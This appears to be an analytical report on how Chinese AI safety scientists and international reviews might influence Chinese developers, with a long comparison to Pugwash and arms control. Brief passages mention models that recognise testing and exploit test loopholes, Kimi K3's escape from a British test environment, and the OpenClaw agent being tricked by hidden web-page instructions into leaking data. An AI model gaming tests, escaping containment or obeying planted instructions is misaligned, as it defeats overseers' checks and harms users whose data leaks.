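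Three of these companies had no contributors in Singapore, but the writers could still include their methods because some of the source material was research papers and product documentation. The examples are therefore evidence of what the companies already did, and here the companies influenced the scientists. Alibaba may have been more directly involved. The writers cite a system for controlling agents' permissions that Alibaba developed with the American companies Cisco and Okta. The first author in the reference is "Liu, D.", probably the contributor Liu Dapeng.

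Companies also have commercial reasons to adopt most of the ten principles. A bank will not buy an agent that might leak its customers' data, and the companion report describes doubts about reliability and security as a barrier to adopting agents. The report leaves out agents that work exactly as their developers built them but pursue harmful goals. It is therefore poor evidence of agreement on loss of control, since a company can follow it without examining its model's goals.

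### How the International AI Safety Report is written

The British government announced the International AI Safety Report at its AI Safety Summit in November 2023 and commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair it, according to the UK government's notice on the advisory panel, *International AI Safety Report*. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Shorter updates appear between editions, including one by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), *International AI Safety Report 2025*, on technical safeguards and risk management.

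According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), more than 30 writers review the research and draft the chapters of the second edition of the International AI Safety Report. Outside specialists check early drafts. Three groups then comment on the full text: a panel nominated by governments and international organisations, a group of senior advisers, and reviewers from companies and civil society. The writers decide which comments to accept, and Bengio has final responsibility. Staff at Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, run the secretariat.

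Zeng Yi was China's panel member for Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025) and its interim version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024). China again nominated a panel member for the 2026 edition. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin were senior advisers for that edition, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was one of the writers.

No Chinese company was among the 18 that reviewed the 2026 International AI Safety Report for industry. The reviewers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, as well as LG and Naver from South Korea and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. They could point out errors or unfair descriptions before publication, a formal opportunity that DeepSeek and Alibaba did not have.

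The United Nations' separate scientific panel on AI has a closer link to a Chinese developer. One of its 40 members is Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba Cloud, according to Fudan University (2026). He now runs another institution, so he doesn't represent Alibaba on the panel.

### Nominating, advising and endorsing

Song and colleagues described the first International AI Safety Report as "backed by 33 governments". This is misleading. The number seems to combine 30 countries with the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD. All 33 could nominate someone to the panel.

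The Chinese government nominated Zeng Yi to read and comment on drafts of the International AI Safety Report, but the nomination did not mean that it agreed with the conclusions. The writers could reject Zeng's comments, and the 2026 panel provided "technical feedback only". Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin also advised the writers, but as prominent researchers rather than government nominees. Kwan Yee Ng had the most direct influence on the wording because she was one of the writers. The 2026 edition carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of any individual writer or adviser, or of any government that supported it.

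Signing an IDAIS statement is stronger evidence of a person's views than advising on a review. Yao personally recommended the Beijing red lines when he signed them, but his work as a senior adviser shows only that he thought the review was worth improving.

China's nomination is still evidence that its government was willing to be associated with a review that treats loss of control as a serious subject. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) counts 29 nominating countries, and the published list includes China but not the United States. According to the UK government, panel members are also to "share and promote the findings" in their own countries. This gave Zeng a reason to present the results to Chinese companies, but it didn't oblige the companies to act on them.

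### What the 2026 edition says about developers

The 2026 International AI Safety Report counted 12 companies that had published or updated a safety framework during 2025. DeepSeek's framework came ten months after that count, so the company had plenty of examples to follow. The report also noted that most such measures remained voluntary, although a few governments had begun to turn some of them into law.

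Several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. This is a useful precedent for Chinese companies because their competitors accepted some burden before anyone had proof of harm. The International AI Safety Report's chapter on managing risk has a section on open-weight models.

The International AI Safety Report also warned that testing before release had become less reliable. Models more often recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a developer can miss a dangerous ability. This affects how much outsiders should trust any company's reassuring test results, including Tencent's finding that Hy4 did not make biological harm much easier.

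### How research documents could reach a company

Senior managers have to decide whether to meet a demand such as withholding a dangerous model, but an engineer can start work on a research problem without them. An engineer at ByteDance who reads that safeguards fail after a few dozen steps of retraining can try to improve them, publish a paper and perhaps get a better job. The company doesn't have to admit that its products are dangerous. In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, Singaporean officials recommended the Singapore Consensus to developers as well as governments.

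Shared test methods could affect even companies that sent nobody to Singapore. Suppose a university group designs a test that retrains an open-weight model for harmful tasks and measures what it can then do. CAICT already tests models from DeepSeek and Z.ai, and two of its staff contributed to the 2026 edition. It could add the new test to its evaluations of these models even if nobody at either company had read the Singapore Consensus. But a company that receives a bad result can still release the model unless a regulator or customer objects.

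The International AI Safety Report would instead give a company's safety staff something to cite. An employee who wants three more weeks of testing can point to a review involving more than 100 experts, some of them Chinese. As with the IDAIS red lines, citing the report avoids the appearance of copying an American competitor.

A weakness of both documents is that a company can accept them and change very little. Research on safeguards does not ensure that developers use them. In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers also need stronger incentives to use them. A company might prefer to support research because it costs less than holding back a model.

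Influence of this kind is also harder to prove than influence from a demand. Both documents collect ideas that others had already published, so similar wording is weak evidence of where a company found an idea. Tencent's biology test of Hy4, for example, addresses a question that the Singapore Consensus recommends studying, namely how much a model helps someone who wants to cause harm. But the Consensus credits OpenAI with earlier tests of this kind, and Tencent could have learned of those directly.

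A citation in a company's model report would be better evidence, particularly if the company cited one of the documents for a specific test and reported the result. A mention in the introduction would show only that someone at the company had read the document. The best evidence would be a change in testing at Alibaba or ByteDance that began after May 2026 and involved the employee who had been in Singapore.

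## How experts change policy, and the Pugwash precedent

A citation or a named employee can link one scientific document to one company. Political scientists have studied a longer process, in which a group of experts persuades governments to adopt its view of a problem. Their best-known example is the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons. Noema likened the IDAIS meetings to Pugwash, which it credits with helping to achieve the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty and several other agreements. Historians are less sure that Pugwash had this influence, and the Chinese AI case differs from the nuclear one in important ways.

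### What makes a group of experts an epistemic community

The political scientist Peter Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, gave the theory its standard form. He defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members have four things in common:

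- values, which give them a reason to act
- beliefs about causes, which tell them what produces the problem and which policies would help
- standards of evidence, by which they decide whether a claim in their field is sound
- a policy enterprise, meaning that they direct their professional work at the same set of problems, presumably because they think people will be better off for it

Haas used the whaling debate, which involved whale biologists, industry managers and environmental campaigners, to show how such a community differs from a lobby. He would expect the biologists to withdraw from the debate if new evidence undermined their beliefs about causes, whereas a lobby would carry on. A whole profession doesn't qualify either, because its members may not share values. Economists, for example, share methods but not values, although a smaller school such as the Keynesians might meet all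 four conditions.

The definition does not require the experts to be right. Haas wanted to explain their political influence and left the quality of their advice aside.

### How advice becomes policy

The process starts with uncertainty. Leaders don't understand how a problem works, and the result depends partly on what other countries do. They may not notice how little they know until a crisis forces them to. Haas added that experts' findings can sometimes have the same effect, when they reach the news and alarm the public.

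Leaders then look for advice. Experts can explain what causes what, show how one problem affects another, and draft policies. They can also change what a government thinks its own interests are. Politicians still make the choice, but experts can narrow their options by convincing them that some are unworkable.

The experts' influence lasts longer if they gain posts in ministries, regulators and advisory bodies. From there they can apply their ideas to routine decisions without having to win the argument each time. Organisations seldom reconsider old choices unless something goes wrong. In the 1970s, for example, Norway's oil ministry regulated offshore rigs with the safety rules it had used for tankers.

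That habit can also work against newcomers. China's internet regulator already has a testing routine built around question banks and forbidden content. Scientists who want the regulator to test for deception or self-copying have to change that routine, which is probably harder than creating one from scratch.

### When experts fail

Experts lose much of their influence when they disagree with each other. According to Haas, politicians then tend to decide on political grounds. He also described leaders who consult experts only to justify a policy they have already chosen, and who can blame the experts if it goes badly. Other leaders use technical data as a reason to wait. But Haas thought experts consulted for these reasons sometimes steer policy in a direction the leaders had not planned.

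An expert community whose members hold no official posts may have good ideas but no way to apply them. Political power also limits experts' influence. Haas included, as a limiting case, a study of the economic settlement after the Second World War, which found that experts could agree only on matters removed from the main political fights. Earlier research on informal networks of officials had similarly found that once an issue became prominent, senior politicians took it over and the networks weakened.

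Sometimes experts' conclusions weaken the case for cooperation. Governments once tried to coordinate international commodity markets, but the effort collapsed after specialists concluded that it would produce no joint gains.

It is hard to say how often experts succeed. *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) found that the idea had hardly developed since 1992, and that most research looked narrowly at groups of scientists. Much of it consisted of single case studies. Scholars are more likely to write case studies about scientists who seem to have changed something than about those who were ignored, so the literature probably makes success look more common than it is.

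Haas proposed a stricter method, in which researchers identify the members of an expert community and their beliefs, trace what the members did, and show which plausible outcomes their influence ruled out. Researchers also compare places where the community was active with places where it was not, before, during and after its involvement. For Chinese AI, the obvious comparison is between companies.

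### Pugwash and the test ban

In 1955 Albert Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell called on scientists from East and West to meet and discuss the danger of nuclear war. The first meeting took place in July 1957 in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia. Participants were supposed to attend as individuals, not as representatives of their countries. Diplomats now call such a meeting a Track II dialogue, in which experts from different countries unofficially discuss matters that their governments negotiate.

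Scientists founded Pugwash partly because they feared radioactive fallout from hydrogen bomb tests, and a test ban was an early subject of discussion. The main obstacle to a ban was verification. Instruments could detect atmospheric explosions from far away, but small underground explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes. The American government therefore wanted to send inspectors to the Soviet Union, but the Soviet government regarded inspectors as spies.

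In September 1962, at a Pugwash conference in London, American and Soviet scientists suggested a way round this. Each country would accept sealed automatic earthquake detectors on its territory, so fewer foreign visitors would be needed. That December the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered President Kennedy three such stations and two or three inspections a year. The Americans wanted at least seven inspections, and the two sides never agreed on a number.

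In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. The clearest Pugwash contribution, the proposal from London, concerned the underground tests that the treaty still allowed. The proposal may still have helped by giving Khrushchev something to offer and keeping the talks going.

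The Cuban missile crisis, which took place in October 1962 between the London conference and Khrushchev's offer, is at least as plausible a cause of the offer. This is consistent with Haas's theory, in which a shock makes leaders want advice, but a frightened Khrushchev might have sought an agreement without any help from scientists.

The political scientist Matthew Evangelista makes the strongest case for the scientists' influence in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), arguing that networks of scientists and physicians affected Soviet arms policy from Khrushchev's time onwards. Physics Today's reviewer found the argument powerful and praised the detailed account of how Khrushchev came to accept a test ban, but also noted that officials in both countries tended to dismiss the scientists as amateurs.

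### Pugwash and the ABM Treaty

The ABM Treaty is better evidence because the idea behind it was so counterintuitive. American arms control specialists argued that defences against nuclear missiles, which most people assume make a country safer, could make both sides less safe. If one country can shoot down missiles, its rival will build more of them, and each will worry that the other could strike first and survive the retaliation. On this view, the two governments should agree to remain vulnerable.

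In *The emergence of cooperation*, Adler (1992) traced the international practice of nuclear arms control to an American epistemic community. There had been no nuclear war to learn from, so leaders' expectations depended on the theories and abstract models these specialists supplied.

Soviet scientists did not accept the argument at first, and their American counterparts at Pugwash worked hard to persuade them, as Evangelista recalled in *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019), a forum on the history of Pugwash. Two American physicists, Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann, presented a paper on missile defence at the Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, in early 1964. A smaller group of Soviet and American scientists that had grown out of Pugwash kept discussing missile defence.

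In June 1967 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, put the same argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, who rejected it. The two governments did not sign a treaty limiting each country to two missile defence sites until May 1972.

The Soviet government adopted an unusual idea that American scientists had been explaining to Soviet scientists for eight years, much as a company might adopt the same unlikely cut-off as a scientists' statement. This doesn't prove that the scientists changed Soviet policy, because Soviet leaders also heard the argument through official channels, including at McNamara's meeting with Kosygin. They also had a selfish reason to accept it, since they could avoid an expensive race in defences that the Americans might win.

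### How much Pugwash itself caused

Insiders wrote much of the early history of Pugwash. Lodovica Clavarino, a reviewer in the 2019 forum, noted that many works on Pugwash are by Joseph Rotblat, who helped found it. She suggested that historians still needed to evaluate Pugwash's effect on military policy and disarmament. By then it was more than 60 years old and had shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with Rotblat.

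Some evidence from the time has the same weakness. In a September 1972 report to the Soviet Academy of Sciences, Mikhail Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet Pugwash group, said its proposals had contributed to six agreements, including the test ban and the ABM Treaty. Evangelista and colleagues describe the report as an attempt to justify continued government support, so Millionshchikov had good reason to exaggerate.

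The Soviet archives did not settle the matter. Matthew Evangelista worked in them and found less than one might hope, according to Russian Peace and Democracy's interview notes, *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*.

It is also unclear how independent the scientists were. During some periods the American participants stayed in close contact with the White House, partly because this made foreign colleagues take them more seriously. In the early 1960s the State Department barred some government advisers from holding separate talks with Soviet scientists through Pugwash. An American physicist who made a proposal might have been expressing his own view or testing one for his government.

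The scientists also disagreed among themselves. In the 1960s, American and Soviet delegates took nuclear deterrence as their starting point, while the Japanese participants wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. The treaties reflected the view of the scientists from the two strongest powers.

Noema's claim is therefore too strong. Good evidence shows that Pugwash carried ideas between the two sides, and there is a reasonable case that it helped Soviet scientists understand the argument against missile defence, but the evidence that either treaty would have failed without it is weak.

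### China and Pugwash

Zhou Peiyuan, a physicist at Peking University, attended the first Pugwash conference in 1957, but China took part for only a few years. Its relations with the Soviet Union were getting worse and it was developing its own bomb, so a test ban that suited the existing nuclear powers was against its interests. China denounced the 1963 test ban treaty and tested its first nuclear weapon the following year. Chinese scientists did not return to Pugwash until the 1980s.

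According to Evangelista and colleagues, the historian Gordon Barrett found that the Chinese government politically controlled its delegation to Pugwash and used it to pursue state interests. Clavarino concluded from this that historians should look for a government's effect on scientists as well as scientists' effect on the government.

China had few specialists in arms control when it returned. During the 1980s and 1990s, a community of them formed among weapons scientists, diplomats and military researchers, and foreign colleagues helped train it. A school on disarmament that Italian members of Pugwash had founded in 1966 held many seminars in China. Chinese weapons scientists also began regular meetings with a committee of the American National Academy of Sciences.

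Chinese policy changed over the same years. China joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992. In September 1996 it signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, two months after its last test. A proponent of the epistemic communities theory would say that the new specialists taught the government to see its interests differently.

The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston examined the rival explanation in "Learning versus Adaptation" (*The China Journal*, 1996). A government learns when it changes its beliefs about what makes it secure, and adapts when it keeps those beliefs but changes its conduct to improve its image or gain some other advantage. If China was adapting, it joined arms control agreements because staying outside made it look irresponsible and because many of them required it to give up little.

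Adaptation can also explain why the Chinese community grew. A government that has entered complicated negotiations needs people who understand them, so the new policy may have created the need for specialists, rather than specialists causing the policy. Haas described much the same disagreement among his contributors. Some expected leaders to defer to credible technical advice, while others expected them to accept only advice that served their existing aims.

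The 1996 treaty doesn't clearly support either reading. China had carried out 45 nuclear tests and the United States more than 1,000, so giving up testing was a real sacrifice for China's weapons designers, which suggests learning. But most other countries supported the treaty, and a government that cared about its image might have accepted a large sacrifice to avoid being the one that blocked it. A sacrifice is good evidence of learning only if few people are watching or asking for it.

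A government or company that has learned will probably keep its precautions when attention moves elsewhere, while one that has only adapted may drop them. Adapting can also lead to learning. A company might hire safety researchers to please foreign customers, and those researchers might later change its managers' minds.

### How far the analogy holds for Chinese AI

Governments owned the nuclear warheads, so once Kennedy and Khrushchev had agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, their own employees carried out the decision. But most Chinese AI models belong to companies. Scientists can persuade the government, which must then write and enforce a rule, or they can persuade perhaps a dozen developers separately. Either way, their advice has to go through one more step than it did at Pugwash, and a company may lose money by following it.

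The protection of the ozone layer is a closer parallel in this respect, because private companies made the chemicals that damaged it. Haas mentioned that one company's atmospheric scientists stood by their findings even though these conflicted with its immediate economic needs. This suggests that a safety researcher at Alibaba or DeepSeek could matter more than another professor's signature, if managers let that researcher speak.

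Chinese scientists have good access to the state. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) explains that academics are often the main channels for policy ideas in China and frequently advise senior leaders. The paper treats a speech by President Xi Jinping as a sign that the group behind CnAISDA, the Chinese network of AI safety institutions, might be influencing the leadership.

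Chinese scientists have less independence than their Western colleagues. Singer and colleagues concluded that the Chinese government probably backed the network mainly to take part in global discussions, while economic growth remained its immediate priority. A professor's signature on an international statement could therefore reflect what the government already permits. The best evidence of influence would be officials adopting a policy that the scientists had asked for and officials had previously resisted, such as independent audits of frontier models before release.

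The analogy is weakest on measurement. A rival can detect the fallout and seismic waves from a nuclear explosion, and the two governments could argue about the number of inspections because they largely agreed on what they were trying to detect. The IDAIS red lines have no numerical thresholds, so evaluators have much less to agree on. In Haas's terms, the signatories share values and a policy enterprise, but their beliefs about causes and their standards of evidence are less settled.

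The argument for limiting anti-ballistic missile (ABM) defences persuaded the US and Soviet governments even though it rested on models of a war that nobody had fought. Compliance with the resulting treaty was easy to check because satellites could photograph missile defence sites, but they can't show whether a Chinese developer such as Moonshot has tested a model for deception.

Shocks that might make managers and officials ask for advice, such as Kimi K3's escape from a British test environment, are easier to find. But AI is far more prominent than it was when the scientists began meeting in 2023. If the earlier research on networks of officials applies here, senior politicians will make more of the decisions themselves and leave the scientists less room to influence them.

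### Three predictions

If the signatories are changing what Chinese developers do in the way Haas described, the evidence from the companies should show the following.

1. Companies with closer ties to the signatories should change earlier and do more than similar companies without them. Z.ai, whose chief executive signed the Beijing red lines, should have tested for them before DeepSeek or Moonshot did. The prediction fails if companies without such ties moved first, or if all of them moved together after a new rule.

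2. Specific ideas from the statements should appear in state standards or official tests after the scientists help to write them, and companies should then change their own testing to match. If the ideas enter the standards and company testing stays the same, the scientists have influenced the state and their advice has stopped there. If companies made the change before the standard existed, the standard did not cause it.

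3. Companies that have learned should take costly precautions that no regulator, customer or investor is asking for. Tests for deception and loss of control are the best place to look, because the proposed export ban concerns cyberattacks and business customers mostly want reliable products. A company that has learned would repeat these tests on each major model, publish bad results and sometimes delay a release because of them. If companies have only adapted, their precautions should cluster around public events and the subjects that regulators have named, and they should weaken when a competitor releases a stronger model.

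## Personal and advisory ties between the signatories and the companies

If the signatories influence companies directly, the companies closest to them should have become cautious first. The ties vary greatly in strength. Two signatories help run Z.ai, while others have only taught a company's founder or published research with its staff. A former teacher can ask a company to delay a model but, unlike its chief executive, cannot order the delay.

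### The professors who founded Z.ai

Z.ai has the closest ties to the signatories of any major Chinese developer. It grew out of the Knowledge Engineering Group, a laboratory in Tsinghua's computer science department, where Tang Jie and Li Juanzi were professors. TechNode's *Alibaba-backed Zhipu AI preps IPO, first among China's top six AI unicorns* (2025) dates the spin-off to 2019 and the company's first work on large language models to 2020. The company and the university then jointly built GLM-130B, a Chinese and English model with more than 100 billion parameters.

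Tang kept his university post, and Tsinghua University's *Newsletter 2021 Q4* (2021) still listed him as a professor in the department two years after the spin-off. The company listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026 as Knowledge Atlas Technology and changed its English name to Z.AI that July, according to HKEX's *Trading Arrangement Notices* (2026).

Two of the founders have signed IDAIS statements. Zhang Peng, the chief executive, signed the Beijing red lines, and Tang, the chief scientist, signed the Venice statement. Both belong to a group of founders and holding companies that have agreed to vote together. The group held about 33.03 per cent of the shares before the listing and 30.22 per cent afterwards, according to a machine-made copy of the prospectus on the website saranormous. These figures may be wrong, because the copy contains errors (Tang is listed as chief executive).

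The founders own much less individually. Simply Wall St's *Knowledge Atlas Technology Joint Stock Company Limited* puts Li's stake at 0.76 per cent, Zhang's at 0.090 per cent and chairman Liu Debing's at 0.21 per cent. But etnet's *Company Information* gives Liu an interest of 20.82 per cent in January 2026. The larger figure probably includes shares he controls through other entities.

Zhang and Li sit on the nine-member board, according to etnet, but Tang does not. Zhang is therefore the signatory with the most direct say over a release, but he still has to satisfy the other directors and shareholders. The company's backers include Meituan, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI startups beat Silicon Valley to the public markets*, and all four train large models of their own.

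If Z.ai is more careful than its competitors, another possible reason is that its government clients expect it to be. Its core business is installing models on clients' own computers, Mo and Chen reported for Reuters in *China's Zhipu posts 132% rise in annual revenue on AI boom*. In the first nine months of 2025, telecommunications companies, most of them state-owned, provided 13.6 per cent of the revenue from this business, and other public-sector clients 29.4 per cent.

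### What Z.ai and MiniMax told investors

A company that sells shares to the public must describe its business and the risks. AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's newsletter, pointed out that the listings of Z.ai and MiniMax gave outsiders a new view of how Chinese developers talk about safety. The two companies went public in the same month, but only one has signatories among its leaders.

According to ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO*, Z.ai tried to present itself as the only major Chinese developer that cares deeply about safety as foreigners understand it. Its best evidence was that it had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a government summit in Seoul in May 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) confirms that Z.ai was the only Chinese frontier company to do so.

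Zhang Peng had signed the Beijing red lines two months before the Seoul summit. The timing fits the idea that the scientists influenced Z.ai, and Zhang connects the two events. But he may have signed both because he already cared about AI safety. The summit's hosts, Britain and South Korea, also wanted a Chinese company on the list, and Z.ai stood to gain from signing. It later chose to list in Hong Kong rather than mainland China to reach more overseas investors, who were the most likely to be impressed by an international safety pledge.

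The rest of Z.ai's prospectus was far more ambitious than cautious. The company described five stages in the development of large language models: pretraining, "alignment reasoning", self-learning, self-perception and consciousness. It warned investors that it could not guarantee reaching the last two. In October 2025, about two months before the prospectus came out, Zhang signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

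Zhang was the only chief executive to sign the statement among the eight companies covered by the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025). Six current employees of Anthropic signed, as did five at Google DeepMind and four at OpenAI, but none of them were corporate leaders. Signing therefore took some independence, but Zhang's company still offered investors a plan that leads to self-learning machines and perhaps to conscious ones.

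Z.ai's spending plan shows no sign of meeting the Beijing statement's demand that a third of research budgets go to safety. In the saranormous copy, Z.ai assigned about 70 per cent of the money from the listing to research on general-purpose models and split the rest equally among its online platform, partnerships and investments, and working capital. Some of the research money may pay for safety work, but the plan doesn't list safety separately.

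MiniMax's largest source of revenue was Talkie, a companion app known in China as Xingye, where users talk to AI characters. The app had about 20 million monthly users in the first nine months of 2025. MiniMax told investors that it expected everyone to have an AI companion who "truly knows them". According to ChinaTalk, the company acknowledged some legal risk to shareholders from misuse of companions but was otherwise optimistic about people becoming emotionally attached to its models. MiniMax also outsources content moderation.

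In the industry section of its listing document, MiniMax included "alignment with humans" among recent technical advances, alongside models that can process longer texts. It meant training on human feedback, which makes a model respond better to people. This is a normal use of "alignment", but it concerns product quality and has little to do with loss of control.

None of the nine directors listed in MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) signed any of the first four IDAIS statements. MiniMax defines its controlling shareholders as its founder, Yan Junjie, and his holding companies. Yicai Global's *China's MiniMax to Become Fastest AI Firm to Go Public* applies that legal term to a group of outside investors, including Alibaba with 13.7 per cent and Tencent with 2.6 per cent. This seems to be a mistake, although Alibaba's stake is large enough to matter.

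The two prospectuses fit the prediction that a company with signatories among its leaders will say more about safety. However, Z.ai sells mainly to institutions, which ask about security, while MiniMax sells entertainment to young consumers. The two companies would probably have written different documents even if Zhang had never met the other signatories. MiniMax, which has no signatory on its board, has since promised safety reviews before it releases the weights of its M4 model.

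### Former students at Moonshot and Tencent

Tang Jie, a signatory, supervised Yang Zhilin's research when Yang studied computer science at Tsinghua. Yang founded and heads Moonshot, one of Z.ai's main competitors, and several of his colleagues also came from the university.

In November 2026, Yang and his former teacher Tang made opposite decisions. Moonshot published the weights of its flagship model, while Z.ai withheld its own. Studying under Tang did not lead Yang to a shared approach to open weights between the two companies. Tang also has a commercial interest in Z.ai, so Yang would have reason to be suspicious if Tang advised him to hold back a model.

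Andrew Yao has probably taught more future AI executives than any other signatory. In 2005 he started a selective undergraduate programme at Tsinghua, usually called the Yao Class. Its graduates include Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist. According to Tsinghua University, Andrew Yao is now dean of both the Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences and the College of Artificial Intelligence. He started the IDAIS series with Zhang Ya-Qin, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

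That gives Tencent a weak link to the most prestigious signatory. If Yao Shunyu had anything to do with Tencent's biology test of Hy4, he more likely took the idea from OpenAI, where he worked after his doctorate at Princeton, than from Andrew Yao, his undergraduate dean. The Yao Class teaches theoretical computer science, and most of its graduates had left before Andrew Yao began signing AI safety statements.

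### Baidu, Alibaba and DeepSeek

Zhang Ya-Qin had real power at Baidu as its president, but he left in 2019, four years before the first IDAIS meeting. In a lecture that AI Safety in China summarised in 2026, he said that the threat of people misusing AI for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons had risen from "low" to "medium", and that deception by models was becoming a more prominent problem. He still expected artificial general intelligence to take another 15 to 20 years.

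No Baidu employee signed any of the first four IDAIS statements, though Zhang may have privately tried to interest his former colleagues in them.

Alibaba's best-known link to international scientific work is Wang Jian, the founder of its cloud business and a member of the United Nations' scientific panel. He did not sign any IDAIS statement up to and including the one from the Shanghai meeting. In 2024 he signed the Manhattan Declaration, which called for scientists and governments to cooperate on AI risks, and he has argued that countries should discuss AI development within a risk framework. Since July 2023 he has directed Zhejiang Lab, a research institution that the provincial government set up. He may still know influential people at Alibaba, but he doesn't decide what the company releases.

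Ties to DeepSeek are harder to find. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, studied at Zhejiang University, not in the Tsinghua laboratories that produced Z.ai and Moonshot. No DeepSeek employee signed any of the first four IDAIS statements, and the Future of Life Institute found none among the signatories of the superintelligence statement. Even so, Liang and his staff may well know signatories personally.

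There is at least one research link. In 2025, DeepSeek staff and researchers from Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, which Zhang Ya-Qin founded, published a paper on making reward models more accurate. Reward models score a model's answers during training. Zhang was not an author.

Liang can reach the government without professors' help. Singer and colleagues recount that he quickly received invitations to meet Premier Li Qiang and President Xi Jinping after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. A company with such access can learn what officials want directly from them.

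### Joint research and what became of it

Joint research gives scientists access to a company without a formal role there. It can also leave evidence of the connection, because a paper lists its authors and a later product may use the paper's method.

OpenClaw, software that lets an AI model carry out tasks on a user's computer, spread quickly in China in early 2026. Government agencies warned that attackers could trick it into leaking data by hiding instructions in web pages. Researchers from Tsinghua and the payments company Ant Group responded with a five-layer security framework covering the agent's whole lifecycle, according to AI Safety in China.

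Tsinghua, a university with signatories among its academics, cooperated with Ant on this work, but that is weak evidence of the signatories' influence. Tsinghua has thousands of academics, and the newsletter does not name a signatory among those who did the work. Ant also has a commercial interest in agents that do not leak payment details. A published framework may never reach a product. To show that this one did, someone would have to find its checks in Ant's software or get an Ant engineer to confirm that the company uses them.

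Some other work on OpenClaw was closer to practical use. CAICT and two universities disclosed a vulnerability and supplied a patch. The Beijing AI Safety Institute, which Zeng Yi directs, released a tool for auditing the software's security. A developer can use either without knowing Zeng or sharing his views about catastrophic risk.

Yang Yaodong's alignment group at Peking University has come closer to a company's own model. The group developed Safe RLHF, which trains one model to score how helpful an answer is and another to score how harmful it is. The developer then trains the chatbot to be as helpful as possible while keeping the average harm score below a chosen limit. The limit is meant to stop an answer's helpfulness from making up for its being somewhat dangerous, which can happen when a single score covers both.

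Several members of Yang's group, including Ji Jiaming and Dai Juntao, co-wrote the technical report on Baichuan 2, an open-weight model from the Beijing start-up Baichuan. The report has a section on safety training, so they probably helped make a commercial model safer, though this does not establish that Baichuan used Safe RLHF. The report came out in September 2023, a month before the first IDAIS meeting and six months before Yang signed the Beijing red lines, so the statements cannot have caused this work.

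Yang was also in the writing group for the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, along with Qiao Yu of Shanghai AI Lab, two people from Tencent and two from MiniMax. This is the only contact documented here between a signatory and MiniMax. However, the group was large, and its members may have done little more than comment on the same draft.

Huang Minlie's research had a clearer commercial result. Huang, a Tsinghua professor who contributed to the 2025 Singapore Consensus, leads a group that has built tests for unsafe answers from Chinese chatbots. In 2023 the group also worked with Z.ai, then called Zhipu, on CharacterGLM, a model that plays fictional characters in conversation. Zhipu later sold developers access to a version of it. The collaboration therefore helped Zhipu enter much the same market as MiniMax's Talkie.

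Other methods from joint research have reached products because they saved money. Moonshot runs its Kimi chatbot on Mooncake, a system it developed with Tsinghua researchers. Mooncake avoids repeating calculations, so the company can serve more users with the same chips. Zhang Ya-Qin's institute and ByteDance have a joint laboratory, which in 2025 published DAPO, a method for training models to reason. Both cases show that a company can adopt university research quickly when it wants to.

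The oldest of these links goes back to the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Huang Tiejun, who later signed the Beijing red lines, led the academy in 2021 when it released Wu Dao 2.0, then one of the world's largest language models. Tang Jie headed the project. Several years before the academy's leaders signed any statement on red lines, it helped build the skills and reputation that Z.ai later used commercially.

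### From a tie to influence

The table grades each person by the strongest company tie described above. "Not established" means no company role is documented here, though one may exist.

| Scientist | Link to a company | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang Peng | Chief executive and director of Z.ai | Holds power |
| Tang Jie | Co-founder and chief scientist of Z.ai; taught Moonshot's founder | Holds power |
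| Andrew Yao | Started the programme that trained Tencent's chief AI scientist | Taught a senior employee |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | President of Baidu until 2019; his institute works with ByteDance and has published with DeepSeek | Held power in the past; shares research |
| Huang Minlie | His group worked with Z.ai on CharacterGLM | Shares research |
| Yang Yaodong | Members of his group worked on Baichuan 2 | Shares research |
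| Huang Tiejun | Led the academy where Tang Jie built Wu Dao 2.0 | Shared research in the past |
| Zeng Yi | – | Not established |
| Xue Lan | – | Not established |

None of these ties is a formal advisory post at a frontier developer, which would be a natural way for a company to get a scientist's advice. AIR Net (2025) lists Zeng's posts at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and his Beijing institute, both outside the companies. Xue advises the government, so he would be more likely to influence a company through regulation than through a personal contact on its board.

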